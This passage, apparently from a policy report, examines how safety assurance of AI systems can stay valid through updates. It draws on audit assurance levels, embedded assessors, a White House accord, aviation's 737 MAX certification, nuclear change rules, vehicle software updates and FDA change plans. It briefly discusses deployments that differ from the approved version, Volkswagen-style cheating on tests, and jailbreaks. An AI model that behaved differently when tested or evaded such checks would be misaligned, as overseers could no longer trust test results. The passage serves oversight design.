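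An AAL-1 auditor of the shop might send fraudulent requests to a copy of the assistant that the shop provides. At AAL-2, she might also read the server's change log and interview the employee who approves refunds. An AAL-4 auditor would have to verify that the approved version was the one answering customers, even if the shop tried to fool her. Jin and colleagues' attestation method can't yet do this for a model that runs outside the secure hardware.

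A higher assurance level makes a finding more reliable when it is made, but doesn't keep it valid for longer. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They therefore want every finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. For example, a finding that 0.6% of fraudulent requests succeed at the shop with a $50 approval threshold would lapse as soon as someone raised the threshold.

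This rule is stricter than an expiry date and fits the problem better, but the list of assumptions has to be well chosen. If the list is so broad that every change cancels a finding, then at a company that makes 50 changes a year, the average finding lasts about a week. If the list is too short, a finding may stay in force after a change has made it false. The rule also depends on the company telling the auditor what has changed, unless the auditor can see the changes herself.

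Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine governance and safety culture periodically, and review major releases and serious incidents when they happen. Automated monitoring would track the behaviour of the programming interface and changes to the configuration. For the shop, this might mean a yearly interview with the finance director, a test of each new model and a nightly check of the refund limit.

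They also want auditors to define their own measures instead of only checking the ones the company has chosen. That would avoid the main weakness of ETSI's method, which is that the company leads in setting its own limits. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, or for AIUC, so some would benefit if the proposal succeeded. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a good reason to take their call for a body that audits the auditors seriously.

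### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An assessor who works inside a company all year doesn't have to wait for an event that requires a new assessment. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the resident examiners regulators place in large banks. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

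Suppose an engineer at one of these companies relaxes a filter for some customers. Nobody treats the change as a new release, so no law or framework requires a report, and a visiting auditor might never hear about it. An embedded assessor could read the discussion the same day and ask whether anyone had rerun the tests. The assessor could also notice things that nobody would put in a report, such as a safety team that keeps losing arguments about release dates.

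But six people can't follow everything at a company that builds several models at once. OpenAI's assessors also work within an agreed scope, and they may be no better able than anyone else to see a problem outside it.

How much the public learns depends on assessors' rights to publish. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Some secrecy is necessary, since a detailed account of a weak safeguard might help attackers.

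Delays are a particular problem when evidence goes out of date. OpenAI's last three main releases came about two months apart, so a report that took a month to write and another month to clear could describe a model that OpenAI had already replaced. Redactions can cause a similar problem if they hide which version the assessor tested. A published report should at least leave the version, date and scope unredacted.

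METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which may help it recognise good and bad practice but could also make it reluctant to lose access to either. Both companies invited their assessors, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies signed a two-page accord with President Trump. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, which later statements list as SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord describes four layers of checks:

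1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Large companies already organise financial auditing in much the same way, and the order is sensible. At the shop, the support manager would watch the refund count, the internal auditors would check her work, an outside firm would check the controls again, and the directors would hear about any problem that nobody fixed.

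The original accord had no dates, but the White House published some after a meeting on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies only "aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

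These dates are deadlines for setting up the system of checks. As Stan notes, none of them is a deadline for finishing an audit, and the published commitments include no date, change or incident that would trigger a second one. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, before the auditor had examined anything. Its minimum standards aren't due until a month later, so at first the auditor may have little to compare the controls with.

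The commitment to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" suggests continuing work. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, had already reported in October that the government's AI task force told the companies to report incidents. But the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding, according to Mascellino, and said AI companies should police themselves.

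Desai also points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a team to attack its models for six months, while the other pays a firm to read its policies for a week. Desai's firm would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but her point is correct. If all the reports carry the same label, a buyer can't tell a demanding audit from an easy one.

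### *Certified Safe* and certificates without regular renewal

All these arrangements are based on the assumption that someone must keep checking. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing the most powerful AI models in the United States, states that "model certifications need not require regular renewal". It is the clearest case for a lasting certificate, but it attaches so many other duties to the certificate that it hardly supports checking only once.

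The proposal borrows from the way the Federal Aviation Administration approves types of aircraft. A new regulator would oversee any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The process has five phases:

1. The developer reports how much computing power it plans to use.
2. It applies for permission to train. The application predicts the model's abilities at several points during training and describes the safety and security measures.
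3. While the model trains, the regulator compares its abilities with the predictions and can pause training if they are far too low. The two sides also agree on what the developer must prove before release, and how.
4. The developer runs the agreed tests. The regulator, which has full access to the model, repeats a sample of them and may keep its choice of tests secret.
5. After release, the developer follows instructions for keeping the model safe.

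The certificate specifies the conditions under which the developer may deploy the model, and any other deployment is illegal. It has no regular renewal date because the frontier of AI moves so quickly. *Certified Safe* doesn't explain this reasoning further, but presumably a developer will replace its model before a renewal would be worthwhile. The proposal puts the gap between generations at one to two years, so if certificates lasted four years, like those in the EU, developers would retire many models before the first renewal.

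The fifth phase replaces renewal with continued supervision. The regulator and the developer periodically test the model using the best available methods for bringing out its abilities, because new supporting software can make an old model more powerful. The developer reports incidents and near misses, and tells the regulator before it fine-tunes the model to fix a safety problem. Inspectors visit more often when the risk is higher. If they find violations, the regulator can fine the developer or suspend or revoke the certificate.

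*Certified Safe* and the supporters of continuous assurance disagree less than the paper's best-known sentence suggests. Both call for new tests while people are using the model. They differ on who has to act when nothing obvious has happened. With a renewal date, the developer must show again that the model is safe or lose the certificate. Under *Certified Safe*, the certificate stays valid until the regulator finds a reason to withdraw it. A regulator with too few inspectors might therefore leave an unsafe model in use because nobody had retested it.

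The proposal is also more lenient about changes made after certification than before. If the developer fine-tunes the model during the approval process, it has to repeat a large, representative sample of all the tests. After release, the regulator should generally let the model stay in use and repeat only some tests, depending on how significant the change is. This is reasonable because pausing a model until all the tests are done might delay an urgent repair, but fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals after release as well as before.

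A more basic problem is that the developer's certificate covers only the model, not the systems people build with it. The deployment conditions would cover some of the surrounding safeguards, but the shop could raise its approval threshold without changing the model or breaking any condition of the certificate. Whoever certifies the model can't take responsibility for every shop that rents it, so the shop still needs its own tests.

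An AI developer might get approval for one model and deploy another. *Certified Safe* lists such unapproved deployment among the deepest challenges its proposal faces, and suggests hardware checks and protection for whistleblowers. It cites as a warning Volkswagen, whose software in 11 million vehicles reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. Renewing certification every four years wouldn't solve this problem, because Volkswagen could have passed the same laboratory test again. Unannounced checks on the system customers use would be more likely to catch this kind of cheating.

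### What a fixed assessment does better

A fixed assessment before release gives the regulator leverage, because a developer that wants to sell a product has a strong reason to answer questions. *Certified Safe* quotes a report on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that calls this power a "big stick". Once a million people depend on a system, switching it off harms some of them, so a regulator will hesitate to do it. Continuous assurance can then become a long series of warnings, none of which seems serious enough to justify switching the system off. To prevent this, the shop's bundle states in advance which results would lead to approval being withdrawn, but someone still has to be willing to withdraw it. The difficulty of stopping a system already in use is a strong reason to keep requiring approval before release, but it doesn't mean a company can stop testing afterwards.

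A fixed assessment also examines a system that stays the same throughout. Outside experts may need weeks to understand a system, and if the company keeps editing it, their report will mix findings from different versions and match none of them. Continuous assurance can avoid this problem if the company freezes each version and tests it before release, though each result then applies for a shorter time. This doesn't work for a model that learns continually, which has to be held to the limits set in advance instead.

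A dated statement also makes responsibility easier to assign. If an auditor signs a statement about 3 March that was false on that date, she made the mistake. If it was true and the shop then raised its approval threshold, the shop made the mistake. Responsibility is less clear with a live data feed. If the auditor's software shows a rise in fraudulent refunds at 2 a.m. on a Sunday and she reads it on Monday, the shop may say it relied on her to raise the alarm, and she may reply that managing refunds was never her job.

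A contract can require the company to act and the auditor to check whether it did. Under the AI Act, the provider's responsibility already continues after an assessment. A provider that signs a declaration of conformity takes responsibility for compliance and must keep the declaration up to date, according to Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act. The notified body doesn't take on that duty by issuing a certificate.

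For small companies, cost may be the best argument against requiring an outside audit after every change. If six of the shop's 400 daily refund requests are fraudulent, it receives about 2,200 fraudulent requests a year. If their success rate rose from 0.6% to 3% and nobody noticed for a year, the shop would make about 66 fraudulent payments instead of 13. At $50 or less each, the extra loss is at most $2,650. Few outside audits cost so little, so the shop would waste money by paying for one each time. It can rerun its own tests and ask for outside help with larger risks, such as leaks of customers' addresses.

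For a developer whose model might help someone make a biological weapon, however, the harm from a single failure could exceed the cost of all the audits. Even then, auditors don't need to repeat every test. They can rerun the automated tests cheaply and use change-impact analysis to find which of the expensive ones are necessary. Desai adds that audits which only the largest companies can afford would leave gaps in the rest of the market. Requirements should therefore grow with the possible harm, as they do in the state laws that apply only to large developers.

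Finally, an auditor who visits only once has less chance to become friendly with the people she is judging. An assessor who works alongside the safety team for a year may start to share its assumptions, accept the company's usual practices as normal, or hesitate to embarrass people she likes. Experiments on auditors suggest that these concerns about independence deserve attention.

An auditor who visits briefly once a year and wants to be hired again also has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also want to explore ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Companies could also rotate embedded assessors and have them supply the evidence,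 while an outsider who has never met the team decides whether it is good enough.

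## Aviation and nuclear power: approval followed by controlled change

*Certified Safe* took its idea of a lasting certificate from aviation, where an approval can stay valid for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967, and Boeing was still amending that certificate fifty years later. After the first approval, regulators in both aviation and nuclear power control design changes, collect fault reports and can order repairs. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, show how such a system can fail even when everyone follows the procedure.

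### How an aircraft keeps its approval

A type certificate covers a design, so every aircraft that matches the design shares the same evidence. A manufacturer that wants to change the design must first classify the change as minor or major. The US rules, published online in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, define a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that matters for airworthiness. The manufacturer can get a minor change approved, through a method acceptable to the FAA, before submitting any data. Almost all other changes are major. For a major change, the manufacturer must supply data, show that the change and the areas it affects meet the requirements, and sign a statement saying so.

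An AI company could sort its changes the same way, but minor ones would be harder to recognise. An engineer can weigh a new seat before installing it, whereas xAI apparently discovered the effect of an outdated line in Grok's prompt only after the update was live.

Manufacturers also must report certain failures and defects, such as fires and flight-control malfunctions, generally within 24 hours of establishing that they happened. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to everyone who operates that type of aircraft. The directive may require an inspection, a repair or a new procedure. If the design has to change, the certificate holder must submit a new design for approval and then send the details to all operators.

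This part of the system would suit AI models that developers host themselves, because a developer can correct every copy within hours, much faster than airlines can repair a fleet. But a directive couldn't reach every copy of a model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody keeps a register of copies and their owners as regulators do for aircraft. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as a defect. A jammed flap clearly does, but a single bad answer may be within the error rate that the developer promised.

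### Which rules a changed aircraft must meet

The FAA keeps tightening its design requirements, so it needs a rule for old designs that change. In FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000), it explained that manufacturers were designing fewer completely new products and making more changes to existing ones. The resulting rule, 14 CFR 21.101, works together with a neighbouring one roughly as follows:

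1. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would need a substantially complete investigation of the aircraft, the manufacturer has to apply for a new type certificate.
2. Otherwise, the change and the areas it affects must meet the requirements in force on the day the manufacturer applies.
3. The manufacturer may use older requirements if the change isn't significant. It may also use them for areas that the change doesn't affect, or where the newer requirement would be impractical or add little safety.

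The FAA has to judge a change's significance together with all earlier relevant changes, which should stop a manufacturer from splitting a big change into small ones. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft's general configuration changes or the assumptions behind its certification are no longer valid. An application for a large passenger aircraft expires after five years. If approval takes longer, the manufacturer has to apply again or move its application date later, and may then face newer requirements.

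If every improvement meant bringing the whole aircraft up to date, manufacturers might leave old designs unimproved. The exceptions reduce that risk, but they also allow parts of an old design to remain exempt from new requirements indefinitely. The EU's AI rules create a similar incentive to leave older systems unchanged, since a significant design change can bring them under the new requirements.

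The test about assumptions would work well for AI, and it resembles the rule Brundage and colleagues propose for audit findings. The exception for unaffected areas is harder to apply. A new radio probably won't weaken an aircraft's wing, but a model's refusals and tone depend on the same weights, so any retraining can affect both.

### The 737 MAX

The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the original 737. Boeing wanted more efficient engines to compete with Airbus, and putting new engines on an existing aircraft cost about $3 billion by one estimate, compared with about $10 billion for a new design. The new engines were larger and changed how the aircraft handled in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS. If readings from a single sensor showed the nose pointing too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail,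 to push the nose down.

At first MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing then extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

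Boeing's safety assessment did not keep up with changes to MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine non-US aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the assessment covered revision C of the software requirements. Revision D extended MCAS to lower speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The team found no documented safety analysis of MCAS after revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need for a new assessment.

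A versioned control bundle could have exposed this gap, because software can easily detect that an assessment refers to revision C while the product contains revision E. It couldn't have shown that Boeing's reason for skipping the assessment was wrong, because that required someone to ask how the larger movement would affect an aircraft and its crew.

Boeing hadn't changed the sensor that fed MCAS from the previous 737, and MCAS didn't affect how it worked, so the sensor fell outside a review of "the change and areas affected by the change". But a false reading from it could now make MCAS push the nose down. The review team wants the FAA to add "areas affecting a change" to the assessment, and to assume that a change affects the whole aircraft until the manufacturer shows otherwise.

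AI companies can make the same mistake when they give a model a new tool. If a shop's order database sometimes shows the wrong address, customers get annoyed. If the shop then lets its AI assistant send replacement goods without checking, the same error sends goods to strangers. The shop has to trace each change to the parts that rely on it and the parts it relies on.

Boeing's engineers also considered MCAS familiar because a military tanker already used it. The tanker's version had at least two sensors and could move the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the controls. The MAX's version had none of these protections, so the tanker's record was weak evidence that MCAS would be safe on the MAX.

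### Four seconds

Boeing relied on pilots to correct a false activation of MCAS. It assumed they would need about one second to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move only a little over one degree in that time. A full movement of 2.5 degrees would take about nine seconds.

The joint review found no studies to support the four-second figure, which came from guidance for test pilots. Airline crews, unlike test pilots, don't know which fault is coming. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond, and Boeing recorded that the result would have been catastrophic. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this with the FAA.

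Boeing also assumed that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the stabiliser to its normal position each time. On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counteract it and other alarms distracted them.

Boeing's probability calculation had another weakness, a step that the joint review said was not a standard way to show compliance. Boeing rated the failure "hazardous", so its probability could be no more than one in ten million. To meet this limit, Boeing multiplied the chance of a system failure by a one in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight range. The system failure itself could therefore be as likely as one in 10,000.

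The four-second figure is a good reason for the shop to test its employee with unannounced planted frauds on a busy evening.

### What the FAA's assessors knew

A May 2012 briefing for the FAA ran to 482 slides and mentioned MCAS in only two lines of text, according to Insurance Journal (2020). In 2013, Boeing employees agreed to treat MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to an internal email, "there may be greater certification and training impact" if they emphasised it as a new function.

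On the morning of 30 March 2016, senior Boeing managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Later that morning, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the committee couldn't establish whether the Boeing pilot did.

Boeing says that it told the FAA about the wider speed range many times and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) explains that FAA flight-test staff did know, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training did not. The joint review found that descriptions of MCAS were scattered across many documents and several disconnected groups.

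The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. It initially kept two MCAS-related safety analyses for itself, but handed over their final approval in the last months before certification. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers. According to the joint review, delegation is acceptable in principle, but there were signs of undue pressure on Boeing's reviewers, and closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

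AI regulators will probably have to delegate too, since no government can test every new prompt. They need to review the important changes themselves, which is difficult if the company decides which changes to report. The FAA relies on the manufacturer to identify significant changes, according to a 2021 inspector general's report that The Columbian quotes. A regulator could instead receive every change automatically and choose which ones to review. For software this would take little work, although someone would still have to read the changes.

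In 2021, the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded, as the joint review had in 2019, that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The rule worked for separate changes, but it didn't require anyone to analyse how all of them interacted in an aircraft with a crew. The inspector general asked the FAA to update the rule, and his office's website still lists that recommendation as open.

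### After the first crash

The FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive nine days after the Lion Air crash. It instructed crews on how to respond if the stabiliser moved by itself, but the software stayed the same. Earlier experience suggested that new instructions might not be enough. After a 2005 crash, the FAA had ordered 737 crews to put on oxygen masks whenever the altitude warning sounded. The warning later sounded with an FAA inspector in the cockpit, and the crew did not put on their masks.

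In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a software fix, the MAX could have more than 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, assuming a fleet of 4,800 aircraft and a 30-year life. But the agency expected a fix by July 2019. If every aircraft carried the same risk every year, 387 aircraft flying for seven months would have only about a 2% chance of another crash.

The estimate assumed, however, that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly, an assumption that the first crash had put in doubt. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft before Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after every other aviation authority had done so.

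The joint review suggests that after a fatal crash, the FAA should accept only 10% to 25% of the risk it would normally tolerate while waiting for a repair. An AI regulator could adopt a similar rule, because a serious incident, besides causing harm, is evidence that the earlier risk estimate may be wrong.

Boeing changed the MAX's MCAS software to use two sensors. Before the FAA recertified the plane in November 2020, it checked the design changes itself instead of delegating this to Boeing, HSToday reports. Even so, Boeing inappropriately influenced a simulator test of pilots' reaction times, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Retesting after a failure gives a company another chance to coach the people taking the test.

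### Nuclear changes without prior approval

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets plant operators make many changes without asking first. Its rule for this, 10 CFR 50.59, starts from the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents that it must withstand. Under the version adopted in 1999, an operator needs a licence amendment if a change alters the technical specifications in its licence or would do any of the following:

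- increase the frequency of an accident already in the report, or the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, by more than a minimal amount
- increase the consequences of such an accident or malfunction by more than a minimal amount
- create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a new kind of result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
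- depart from the methods that the report used to show that the plant is safe

The operator keeps a written evaluation of each change it makes this way and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years.

These questions also apply well to AI. Raising the shop's approval threshold increases the possible loss from fraud, and letting the assistant change delivery addresses makes a new kind of failure possible. The question about methods is useful because a company could otherwise improve its safety score by choosing an easier test. But AI companies mostly lack the report that the questions refer to, and if they never estimated how likely an accident was, they can't tell whether a change has made it slightly more likely.

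Operators can also get the answers wrong. Southern California Edison used this rule when it replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant in California. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked, and more than 3,000 tubes turned out to be worn. Edison closed the plant permanently the following year, and people still disagreed about whether the change had needed a licence amendment. The designers' computer model had underestimated how fast steam would flow past the tubes. A review that starts from the same calculations is unlikely to catch that kind of error, so an AI company should have someone else design some of its tests.

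### Resident inspectors and performance indicators

The NRC also stations inspectors at operating plants, usually at least two per site. They can enter the control room unannounced, watch repairs and read maintenance records. Unlike the assessors now embedded in AI companies, they work for a regulator, and the plant can't send them away. The NRC reassigns them after a few years so they don't become too close to the staff.

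An inspector at an AI company would need access to code changes and live logs more than an office on site. Being on site also doesn't guarantee that an inspector will notice a problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither the resident inspectors nor the NRC's ratings of the plant had revealed it.

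Those ratings combine inspection findings with performance indicators, which operators report every quarter. One indicator counts unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation and is green for up to three, white for more than three, yellow for more than six and red for more than 25. Worse colours bring more inspections. President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to rewrite its regulations and revise this oversight programme, so the details may change.

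AI regulators could copy the graded response, which gives them options between doing nothing and switching a system off. Finding something to count is harder, because a successful jailbreak may leave no sign, while everyone at a plant notices when a reactor shuts down. AI indicators would therefore have to include seeded tests. Even a clear count can mislead, because an emergency shutdown is a safety control working as intended, yet an operator who wants to keep a green rating has a reason to avoid one.

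### The ten-year review

Many countries also require a review of the whole nuclear plant, usually every ten years. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide to these reviews, SSG-25, divides the work into 14 safety factors, including design, ageing, human factors and experience from other plants. Reviewers compare the plant with both current standards and those it originally had to meet, then judge its strengths and weaknesses together. The operator must find the gaps and make reasonable improvements, but doesn't have to rebuild the plant to the latest standard. The United States relies on continuous oversight and licence renewals instead.

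A periodic review can catch problems that reviews of individual changes miss. Several small modifications may each be harmless but interact badly, experienced staff retire, and researchers discover new hazards. Under the aviation rule, an unchanged part might never have to meet a new requirement, but a periodic review would still cover it. Reviews can also fail when an impressive document hides poor analysis, as happened with the safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft.

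Periodic review also makes sense for AI, but the interval should be shorter than in nuclear power. ChatGPT is only four years old, and a nuclear review can take up to three years. The shop might review everything once a year against current attacks and law, even if no single change had triggered a retest.

### Why AI needs different intervals and evidence

| | Aviation | Nuclear power | AI systems |
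|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of change | About five years from application to certificate for the 737 MAX | Many large modifications wait for refuelling shutdowns, 18 to 24 months apart | Days for prompts and filters, months for new models |
| Knowledge of how failures arise | Good for parts, weaker for software and crews | Good for equipment, weaker for rare combinations | Poor, especially for new abilities |
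| Identical units | 387 MAX aircraft in March 2019 | Few, because most plants differ | Any number of copies of one model |
| Adversaries | Few, and security keeps most of them out | Few, and security keeps most of them out | Any user can try an attack |

The faster pace makes it impractical for a regulator to approve every change to an AI system in advance. Companies will have to screen most changes themselves, as nuclear operators do, but with less knowledge to draw on. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of future AI systems with much more dangerous abilities. Until someone does, developers can't rely on analysis before release as heavily as aircraft manufacturers can, so they need more testing and tighter limits on use.

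Evidence about one copy of an aircraft or AI model is easier to apply to identical copies, but they also have the same design faults. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had more than four months to ground the other Boeing 737 MAX aircraft before a second one crashed. A fault in a popular AI model could cause harm in thousands of places within hours, so the developer needs the power to switch off a feature before it finishes investigating.

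Adversaries make the biggest difference to estimates of failure rates. Aviation engineers can estimate how often a sensor fails from its service record, because publicizing a fault doesn't make it happen more often. But a jailbreak that attackers find only once in a million attempts may work for everyone as soon as somebody publishes it.

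## Road vehicles and medical devices: approving software updates after sale

Carmakers and medical-software companies send new software to products already in use, sometimes several times a year. Regulators don't have time to repeat the full approval for every update, but some updates are too risky to release unchecked. For cars, many countries certify the maker's process for deciding which updates need a new approval. For medical AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a set of planned changes before the company makes them. These two approaches are the closest working models for tying an AI system's approval to its versions.

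### How UN Regulation 156 sorts updates

In Europe, Japan and many other places, a carmaker needs an authority's approval for each type of vehicle before selling it. Steering, brakes and other systems each need approval under a separate UN regulation. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the talks on vehicle rules, covers vehicles that can receive software updates. It doesn't apply in the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles.

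The maker must have a software update management system, which is a documented set of procedures for preparing, checking and delivering updates. An authority audits these procedures and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. The maker then follows roughly these steps for each update:

1. It identifies the vehicles that will receive the update and confirms that the new software works with their hardware and other software.
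2. It traces which other systems depend on the software it is changing.
3. It checks whether the update affects an approved system. The approval documents might need new entries, the old test results might no longer cover the vehicle, or the update might add or switch on a function that the vehicle didn't have when it was approved.
4. If the approval is affected, the maker applies for an extension or a new approval before releasing the update. Otherwise it can release the update without asking, but must record its reasons.
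5. It checks whether the update affects anything else that the vehicle needs to drive safely, and tells the owner about the update.

The rules also cover updates that a mechanic installs by cable, as the software company itemis points out. If an update fails halfway, the maker must be able to restore the previous version, according to the testing company UL Solutions.

As with the 737 MAX, the company decides which changes to bring to the regulator. The main protection is that the regulator has audited how the company decides and can ask for its records. An auditor could pick 20 updates that the company classed as harmless and check whether the old test results still applied.

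Even after an update is approved, national registration laws may prevent the maker from installing it in cars already on the road. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, called for countries to harmonise these laws so that registered vehicles could receive updates that affect their approval.

### The software identification number

An inspector can't tell from a car's model name which versions of its many programs are installed, so Regulation 156 uses an identifier called the RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of another UN regulation. Steering falls under Regulation 79, so the steering software's identifier would start with "RX79", followed by the maker's own number, as UL Solutions explains. An inspector can read the identifier from the vehicle and tell which approval the software belongs to.

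The maker keeps a record of the software versions behind each RXSWIN, with data for checking that nobody has altered them. If a change to the steering software requires an extended or new approval, the RXSWIN changes. If the maker corrects a small fault that doesn't affect the approval, the software version changes but the RXSWIN can stay the same. An RXSWIN therefore identifies an approved state of the steering system, which may cover several software versions.

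The regulation also has versions. *UN R156* (2025), a page on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, lists a proposal that would require each certificate to state which series of amendments it covers, because the newer series may require makers to change their procedures. The shop's bundle has a similar field for the version of its refund policy.

### Driverless cars

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international rules for fully driverless cars (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules are set out in two parallel texts, a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicle types and a Global Technical Regulation that countries with self-certification can also adopt.

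GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists four main duties in its summary of the proposed technical regulation. The maker must have a safety management system, test the cars in simulation and on tracks and real roads, write a safety case, and monitor the cars after deployment. UN News (2026) adds that the management system must be audited and that simulators must meet strict credibility criteria.

A fixed set of tests can't represent everything that happens in traffic, but evidence from real driving accumulates slowly. Suppose a maker wants to show with 95% confidence that its cars have fewer than one serious crash per 10 million km. By the rule for clean tests, it needs about 30 million km without such a crash. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 km a day would take 150 days to cover that distance. If the maker updates the software every month, no single version will be driven that far, so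 the maker has to explain in its safety case why kilometres driven with older versions still count.

How to handle such updates was still under discussion shortly before the vote. A work list from May summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) includes "system updates and thresholds" and the practicalities of monitoring cars in service. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the new rules, but in its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), advocacy director Stefano Ammirati described them as the beginning of a framework that will need further refinement.

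### Predetermined change control plans

A company that wants to make a significant change to an authorised medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again. In 2019 the agency proposed an alternative for AI, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The company submits a predetermined change control plan together with its device. If the FDA authorises both, the company can make the planned changes without another application.

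FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what to include. The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The company lists a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining a model to reduce false alarms. It also states how often it expects to make them and whether software will make them automatically.
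- **Modification protocol.** The company describes how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
- **Impact assessment.** The company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect each other, and what happens if it makes all of them.

The company should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. If a new version fails because of the planned change, the company records the failure and doesn't release that version.

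A manufacturer must follow the protocol as well as stay on the list of changes. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company's plan allows it to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings. But the company can't use the planned method for determining the correct answers, and because it substitutes another, it needs a new application.

The device's intended use must also stay the same. The plan may include retraining the model, accepting images from more types of scanner, or improving results for a group of patients the device already covers. In another hypothetical example, a company retrains a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and finds that the new model can predict instability. The company would have to submit a new application to offer this as a feature, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

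The EU AI Act similarly exempts changes determined in advance, but under the FDA's scheme a regulator reviews the plan first.

### Fibresolve and its second version

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria, shows how a plan works in practice. It analyses lung CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring disease with no known cause, and reports either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive". The FDA authorised the first version in 2024.

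The evidence was modest. In 137 patients with scans of the required quality, Fibresolve flagged 55% of those who had the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly left 82% of the others unflagged (its specificity). The FDA objected to how Imvaria had set its targets (*De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*). Both choices favoured the device, because Imvaria compared the sensitivity with that of experts who used strict criteria and found few cases, but compared the specificity with a fixed 80%, which was lower than the experts' score. The scans dated from 2005 to 2018, so the results might not apply to modern scanners. The FDA concluded that the device offered "a small probable benefit" and required a study with modern scans once the device was on sale.

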